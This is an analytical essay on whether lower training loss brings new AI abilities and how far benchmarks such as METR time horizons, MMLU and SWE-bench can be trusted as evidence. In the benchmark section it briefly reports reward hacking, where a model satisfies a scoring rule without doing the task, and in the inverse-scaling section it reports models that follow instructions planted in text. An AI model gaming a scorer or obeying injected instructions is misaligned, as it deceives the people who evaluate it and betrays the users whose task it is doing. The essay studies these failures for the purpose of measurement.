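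The share of predictable tasks ranged from 7% to 65% depending on the prompt and the run, so the 39% figure is much less exact than it looks. However, all four sets of labels came from one AI model, and those from the strict prompt agreed poorly with all the others. Robertson's challenge also leaves part of the original finding intact, because the model never labelled any of the 13 inverse or trendless tasks predictable. Even in the run with the most predictable tasks, it found no predictable pattern in 16 of the 46. Robertson suggests replacing judgement by eye with a numerical rule, such as requiring the fitted curve to explain at least 90% of the variation in scores.

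The 39% figure measures predictability, not improvement. The two breakthrough tasks count as failures of prediction, but they are what we should expect if the capability-scaling claim is true. The four inverse tasks are more of a problem for the claim. They were the logical reasoning and reading sections of the LSAT (the American law school entrance test), the English section of the SAT, and a set of elementary mathematics questions. Unless those tests were faulty, they refute the strict version of the claim, that every ability improves whenever loss falls. They do not refute a claim about a general tendency unless its defenders have said how many exceptions they expect.

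On the tasks that showed no trend, lower loss may do nothing for the ability, or all the models may still have been too weak to score above chance, like the first two in the ten-step example. Only tests of larger models can show which explanation is right, so the claim can never be refuted if its defenders always ask for a still larger model.

Lourie and colleagues also found cases where switching the text used to measure loss changed which of two set-ups looked better. Anyone testing whether lower loss brings an ability therefore has to specify beforehand which text they will measure loss on.

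### Abilities that arrive too late

The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, had already seen the problem with waiting for larger models. The essay breaks the enthusiasts' argument for scaling into four points:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss could go on falling until it reaches the irreducible randomness of text.
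3. A model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced mathematics perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Models become more capable fast enough, as loss falls, for this to matter.

The blogger accepted the first three points and rejected the fourth. The first three could be true even if a noticeable gain in intelligence took 10¹⁰⁰ times the compute. Most of the important abilities might also depend on the last tiny fraction of loss above the irreducible minimum, where differences between models are too small to measure. Nobody could then build the predicted model. The capability-scaling claim has practical content only if it means that abilities will appear at a scale somebody can afford.

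The essay questions whether GPT-3 was clearly more capable than GPT-2, which was the enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth point. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either prompting had hidden most of GPT-3's ability, or 500 times the parameters had added very little. Prompted tests also mix two abilities, guessing which task the tester means and doing it, and larger models improve at both. In November 2021 nost added that P-tuning, which uses training to find a good prompt, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. This favours the explanation that prompting had hidden ability, at least for models of that size.

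On this basis the essay predicted that larger language models would be very useful but "banal", that they would be no smarter than GPT-2 in any fundamental way, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Its author no longer endorsed every claim when the essay appeared, and by 2026 the prediction about abstract reasoning had failed badly, as OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. That failure doesn't entirely vindicate the enthusiasts, since those models had reinforcement learning as well as lower loss. The objection to the fourth point was also sound when it was made, because the abilities could have turned out to be unaffordable, and people had to build the models to find out.

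### What Pachocki's forecast rules out

Pachocki matched abilities to losses only after the abilities had appeared. He wrote that it was not clear beforehand that they would appear at those values, and Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying more bluntly that nobody on earth had predicted them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham count 13 models in the record. The later ones generally have lower loss, but many other things improved over the same period, so Pachocki could easily have matched abilities to losses even if something else had caused the abilities.

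The mathematics is stronger evidence than the rest because OpenAI tested one kind of ability repeatedly. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Zvi still doubts how much of the improvement came from the lower loss. The results could have started suddenly even if the underlying progress was smooth, because proofs are long. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step proof 0.6% of the time, and raising the accuracy to 99% per step increases that to 37%.

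Pachocki forecast further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Because he gave a range of loss, his forecast is more definite than the statement that larger models may gain new abilities. It would be false if a model reached 0.68 and nothing transformative appeared. But he did not define "transformative" or say which abilities he expected. He also said that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet, so a failure to find any would not show that they were absent.

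The forecast is also likely to come true whether or not lower loss is the cause, since AI is improving quickly in other ways. Suppose the chance that a transformative ability appears in that range is 0.95 if the capability-scaling claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. Seeing one would raise the probability of the claim only from 0.80 to 0.81. Seeing none would lower it to 0.67, but only if people could agree that none had appeared.

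No one knows how much compute it would take to reach that range either, because OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss of its test text. The next table shows how much extra compute a developer would need to get from 0.76 to 0.70 if nothing else changed and the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.155. Chinchilla's results imply two values for the exponent, of which this is the lower, and OpenAI's code may well have a different exponent.

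| Irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Reducible loss at 0.70 | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 5 times as much |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 21 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 160 times |
| 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 280,000 times |

If the irreducible loss were 0.70 or more, no amount of compute would get a model below 0.70. If it were lower, better training methods would reduce the compute needed. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the minimum. This would weaken the objection about abilities that arrive too late, but it also makes his view harder to test unless he says roughly how large a gain to expect from a given fall.

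OpenAI could test the forecast without predicting any particular ability. Before it trains the next model, outside researchers could collect 200 tasks from many fields that the model with a loss of 0.76 fails when given fixed tools and a fixed time limit. OpenAI would then apply the same post-training to the old pretrained model and to a new one with a loss of 0.69, and run both on all 200 tasks. The old model should be rerun because it may pass a few tasks on a second attempt. OpenAI might predict that the new model will solve at least 40 tasks and the old one no more than 10. If both solved about 10, the result would count heavily against the claim that this fall in loss brings new abilities.

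## When a benchmark result counts as evidence

The 200-task test proposed above would be informative only if solving the tasks depended on the abilities in question. People who design and run a benchmark make several decisions that affect the score, and a mistake in any of them can make a capable model fail or let an incapable one pass.

### From an ability to a score

To build the test of 500 scheduling puzzles in the earlier example, a researcher has to choose the tasks, prompt, tools and scoring rule, write an answer key, and reduce the results to one number.

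| Step | How a capable model can fail | How an incapable model can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The puzzles also require something else, such as reading a badly scanned timetable | The puzzles are so alike that one rule of thumb solves them all |
| Answer key | The key is wrong, so correct answers lose marks | The model saw the key during training |
| Prompt and tools | The model runs out of tokens or has no calendar | The prompt gives away part of the plan, or a tool does the planning |
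| Scoring rule | The scoring program rejects a correct schedule in an unusual format | The program only checks that no shifts overlap, so an empty schedule passes |
| Summary number | An average over many easy puzzles hides success on the hard ones | The developer publishes the best of many runs |

The empty schedule is an example of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. This happens often enough to affect published results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

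Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Paul Meehl, whose formula appeared earlier, helped introduce the term to psychology in 1955. Bean and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how designers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Many benchmarks were meant to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning, that have no agreed definition. Only about 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The team's recommendations include defining the ability first, choosing tasks that represent it and studying the mistakes models make.

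Bean and colleagues judged how well researchers had justified their benchmarks, but a poorly justified benchmark can still be a good one. Researchers can test a benchmark by checking whether its scores predict success at the work people care about, but they first have to rule out some simpler faults.

### Wrong keys, leaked answers and saturation

Suppose 10% of the answers in a multiple-choice key are wrong. A model that gets every question right scores 90%, because it loses the mark wherever the key is wrong. A weaker model occasionally gains a mark by making the same mistake as the key. If each question has four options and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, then

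score = 0.9a + 0.1 × (1 − a)/3

where a is the share of questions that the model really gets right.

| True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 72.7% |
| 90% | 81.3% |
| 99% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Improving from 99% true accuracy to 100% raises the score by less than one point, so a graph of scores over time flattens just below 90% even if the models keep getting better. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce at least 70% of the key's mistakes, which it could hardly do without having seen the key.

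MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, has a ceiling of this kind. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and Lee puts the highest score a model can legitimately get at around 93%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 88.7%, and a year later GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. If we divide both scores by 0.935 to allow for the faulty questions, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.5%, which means the newer model made almost a third fewer mistakes. But the raw scores differ by only 1.5 points, and Lee warns that differences this small may be noise.

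Benchmarks with automatic scoring have faulty tasks too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a program tests the code that a model writes to fix each one. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, which it considers relatively low. That is 25 to 50 tasks, enough to matter once the best models solve most of the others.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 52%. One way to look for contamination is to compare results on published and unpublished tasks. METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, without the published tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons changed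 by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks with public solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Testing the model on new tasks of the same type, written after its training, would be a better check than leaving the old ones out.

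In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and faulty test design had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of progress at the frontier (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

A benchmark with a perfect answer key and no leaked questions can still stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A better model could gain at most two points on the first and a tenth of a point on the second. A test that is too hard for current models has the opposite problem, because models of different ability all score zero.

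### When a failure may be the tester's fault

A model may also fail a test because the tester prompted it badly. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, uses the maxim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (sampling means having a model generate answers). A correct proof that the model cannot have copied shows that it can write one, but a model that writes nonsense might still produce the proof if prompted differently. Gwern thought in 2022 that people were using language models in "extremely dumb ways", and pointed to the striking gains from letting a model write out its reasoning before it answered. Testers who had asked the same models for an immediate answer had underestimated them.

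But if a defender of scaling may always ask for a better prompt, no failure can count as evidence. A model that lacks the ability fails every prompt, and the defender explains its failures in the same way as those of a model that has the ability but was badly prompted. Every failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A series of failures can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability without proving it. If the model had the ability and each prompt had a 30% chance of drawing it out, the chance of ten prompts all failing would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the model had or lacked the ability should now give it less than a 3% chance of having it. This assumes that the prompts fail independently, rather than for a shared reason such as a 200-word limit that cuts off every answer.

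The first half of the maxim also has exceptions. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested getting around bad prompting by training the model on the task, or rewarding it for doing the task well, before testing it. The model then doesn't have to infer the task from the prompt alone. If it still fails on new examples after a serious attempt at training, bad prompting is no longer a plausible explanation for the failure.

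Success after training does not show that the model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it. Testers can partly check this by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably supplied the skill. Failure after training is not conclusive either, because the model may have had too few examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Some abilities, such as running a company for a year, have too few examples to train on at all. Outside testers usually can't retrain a company's private model, so they depend on the company to do it.

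### How METR measures a time horizon

METR had to make all of these choices for its time horizon, and critics have objected to most of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to express AI capabilities in terms of human abilities. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range in difficulty from picking out which of several files is likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds, to tasks that take up to 30 hours.

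METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. David Rein of METR explains in an interview, Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that this stops a few very slow people from dominating the result. Where no professional has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

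p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The fit estimates h, the task length at which p is one half (the 50% time horizon), and β, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The table gives p for two models with the same 12-hour horizon but different values of β.

| Task length | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
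| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

The horizon does not measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

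### Why the range is 5 to 66 hours

METR estimates how precise a horizon is by drawing random samples from its own tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each, and checking how much h varies. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

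The range of tasks was a problem earlier too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. But when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and remeasured 14 models, the new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole curve shallower. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

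METR does not know the exact length of its tasks either. It found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length. One rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

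These errors are large when comparing models released close together but small when comparing models released several years apart. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

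### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and don't require working with other people. METR itself had listed these differences from real work and rated each task for "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks in general favor clear-cut tasks because the tasks must be scored mechanically.

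Witkin's other main criticism is of the human completion times. METR had around three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. Hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, though bonuses for finishing successfully and for being the fastest also gave them a reason to hurry. Witkin adds that about a third of the tasks from HCAST, the largest source in the original set, may have had public solutions. In the enlarged set, the figure is 28 out of 157.

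Thomas Kwa, who co-led the project, replied to critics in a post for METR (2026). Kwa accepts much of the criticism that the tasks are unrealistic, noting that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Kwa also agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. But the project aimed to estimate how fast horizons grow, and Kwa argues that errors in the human completion times should have little effect on the estimated growth rate because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

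The arithmetic supports Kwa here. Suppose horizons rise from one minute to 12 hours over several years, an increase of 9.5 doublings. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, both ends shift together and there are still 9.5 doublings. If only the long ones are twice as long as they should be, there are 8.5, and the doubling time is 12% longer than it seemed. The same error matters more over a short period. If horizons appeared to double twice in a year, it would account for one of the two doublings. Kwa passes on a colleague's similar concern that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human times.

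Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because a growth rate measured on tidy software tasks can be accurate and still be a poor guide to other work. Rein gives three reasons for choosing software: METR worries most about risks from AI that can do software and AI research, developers concentrate on these areas, and programs can check the results. Rein concedes that results on software tasks may overestimate what models can do elsewhere. The time horizon is therefore good evidence for a trend on software tasks with checkable results, but much weaker evidence for a claim about all intellectual work.

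### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, objects to the 50% threshold. He was responding to excited commentators who said that Claude Mythos Preview had broken the chart when it reached about 16 hours in May 2026. Marcus answered that it had done so only at 50%, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. A program that fails half the time is no use where people need reliability. In an earlier article, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis had also called it a flawed premise to measure a problem's difficulty by the time a human expert takes to solve it.

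METR agrees that nobody should hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter and have grown at a similar rate. However, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In the table above, changing the curve's slope moves the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to three hours but leaves the 50% horizon at 12 hours. The 50% horizon is more stable, which is a good statistical reason to report it but doesn't make it the most useful figure.

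A 99% horizon would be more useful to many employers, but METR cannot measure one. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults to avoid another false ceiling. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Marcus is right that the chart does not establish that models are reliable, but the 80% figures suggest that reliability has improved. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. If that is correct, the chart is weaker evidence for the capability-scaling claim, but the trend claim is unaffected because it specifies no cause.

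### Two checks against real work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compared benchmark scores with the judgement of project maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, go into a project. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

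The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so their judgments were an imperfect standard too. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

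The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model of each period was included. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

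The second check, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave six much newer models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Hong graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none of the models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let models grade such tests. Results were better on one task, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

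Epoch AI is one research group, and another employer might accept work that it would reject. A single round of testing also can't show whether the gap is closing. But the 17-point difference between two models with almost equal index scores suggests that the index leaves out something that matters at work. If Hong gave the next models the same tasks, and their index scores rose while their grades stayed at 65 to 80%, that would be much better evidence of a lasting gap than the present result.

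### What errors do to passes and failures

People tend to notice a benchmark's faults when they dislike the result. How a fault affects the evidence depends on whether it raises or lowers scores.

| Test | Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that an incapable model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
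| Errors in both directions | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Too lenient | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Too harsh | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |

When a test makes errors in both directions, a pass and a failure are weakened equally as evidence. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 2.3 and a failure divides them by 2.3, whereas the factor for the accurate test would be 19 in both cases. Anyone who discounts a failure on such a test therefore has to discount a pass just as heavily.

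Other errors push scores mostly in one direction. Leaked answers make a test too lenient, so passing it shows little, but failing it after seeing the answers is a very poor result. Wrong answer keys mostly make a test too harsh. SWE-bench Verified seems to have been too lenient. METR's maintainers reviewed code that the automatic tests had rejected on 27 problems and found good code for only one of them, but they turned down about half of the code that had passed. The automatic tests are therefore a weak excuse for a poor score on that benchmark, and a developer who advertises a high score has more to explain.

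## Four counterexamples and how they were answered

Sceptics and researchers have reported many results that seem to count against the scaling hypothesis. In four of the best-known cases, later experiments bear on defenders' explanations. For each case, this section describes what people expected, what happened, which assumption defenders blamed, whether anyone tested that explanation separately, and how things stood in 2026.

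### Tasks on which larger models did worse

If lower loss brings more ability, larger models should do at least as well as smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers received 99 entries, each with plots showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. They also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a quirk of GPT-3 was not enough to win. Because a wrong answer key can produce inverse scaling, they paid people to answer a sample of the questions. Eleven tasks won prizes, and on each, people agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers.

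In Memo Trap, one of the winners, models must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder".

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues suspected that the contest's models were too small. They ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six showed U-shaped scaling, with scores falling as models grew and then rising again, and on one task scores rose throughout.

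| Task | What the model has to do | Trend with PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a symbol in a new sense, such as π for 462 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Inverse |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistake | U-shaped |
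| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase an unusual ending | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" | U-shaped |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a misleading run of examples | Positive |

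The count of six overstates the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens. They describe a strong recovery only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In one NeQA question, for example, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". On their account, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one can identify a beagle as a dog but misses the "not" and picks "dog", and a large one takes the "not" into account. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it implies that still better models should recover on more of the tasks. GPT-4 provided a partial check. It did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had kept getting worse with size, and was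 nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

The tests were partly at fault. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a small model that answers "Yes" to everything scores 100%. The fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0% may only mean that larger models favoured a different answer. The results also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, three of the four inverse trends became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. But most users do not supply a solved example, and even with one, the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

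On the Prompt Injection task, models improved until their training compute reached about 10²¹ operations and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions, including those planted in the text. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist with scale unless developers trained models to tell instructions from other text.

The contest is further evidence against the strict version of the capability-scaling claim. But the contestants were looking for failures, so eleven winners from 99 entries do not show how common inverse scaling is. Sceptics also have reason to be careful about extrapolating these trends. The contest's models spanned about five orders of magnitude of compute, yet several of the declines reversed when Wei and colleagues tested a model with only five times more compute than the largest of them.

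### The bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things named in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recalls guessing that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within a few months of research. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 made these errors because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might be as hard as building general AI.

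They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

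In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with images from Google's Imagen, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its own raters judge the images. The raters accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim.

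| Date | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern's agreement) |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, another blogger gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Forecasters on Metaculus were too optimistic about the timing. They gave a 90% chance that a model would win the bet in 2023, and none did.

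The terms were more lenient than they look. A model that gets each image right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct image in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing this for at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win. GPT-4o did much better than required and got all five prompts right on the first try. A model that was right one time in ten would do that once in 100,000 attempts.

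In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had good grounds for claiming the bet but denied that five prompts showed image composition to be solved. Alexander had himself published a result that gives Marcus some support: GPT-4o failed a harder prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. In *Image generation*, Marcus also asked Google's Imagen 4 for horses riding astronauts and got none in four attempts. By April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle, in a picture shared by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), though one picture does not show how often the model succeeds.

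Alexander's defence was a real prediction because he named the prompts, the standard and the date before anyone knew the result, and he could have lost. He was wrong to expect a solution within months, but he won the bet. Vitor could still say that five correct prompts are not a true solution, but he would then need to describe a harder test that models will keep failing.

The result is weaker evidence that scale was responsible. Surge AI described the bet as a test of whether bigger but not fundamentally different models would fix the errors, but the terms required only correct images. GPT-4o was not simply a larger DALL-E 2, since it is a language model that can also generate images. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that the industry has shifted from using "scaling" to mean parameters and compute to using it for data quality, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning.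 The bet supports a claim about how fast image generation improved, but it supports the capability-scaling claim only if "scaling" covers all of these changes.

### Apple's collapsing puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed on longer versions of simple puzzles. Many people had expected them to succeed because they did so well on mathematics and programming tests. The study used four puzzles whose size the researchers could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. In Blocks World, the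 player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, and at larger sizes every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to reason less, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

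The study compared puzzles of different sizes, not models with increasing compute, so it didn't test whether larger models would do better. Its conclusion therefore bears mainly on the sufficiency claim.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, intended the reply as satire. But one of its objections was correct. River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had been given zero marks on puzzles that cannot be solved. This does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

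Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers to large Hanoi puzzles are too long. Their length can be estimated at about ten tokens per move. The last column of the table shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
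| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

The answer exceeds 64,000 tokens only with 13 or more disks, but most of the models collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged their limits or wanted to keep the answer short. This is a different explanation and needs its own test.

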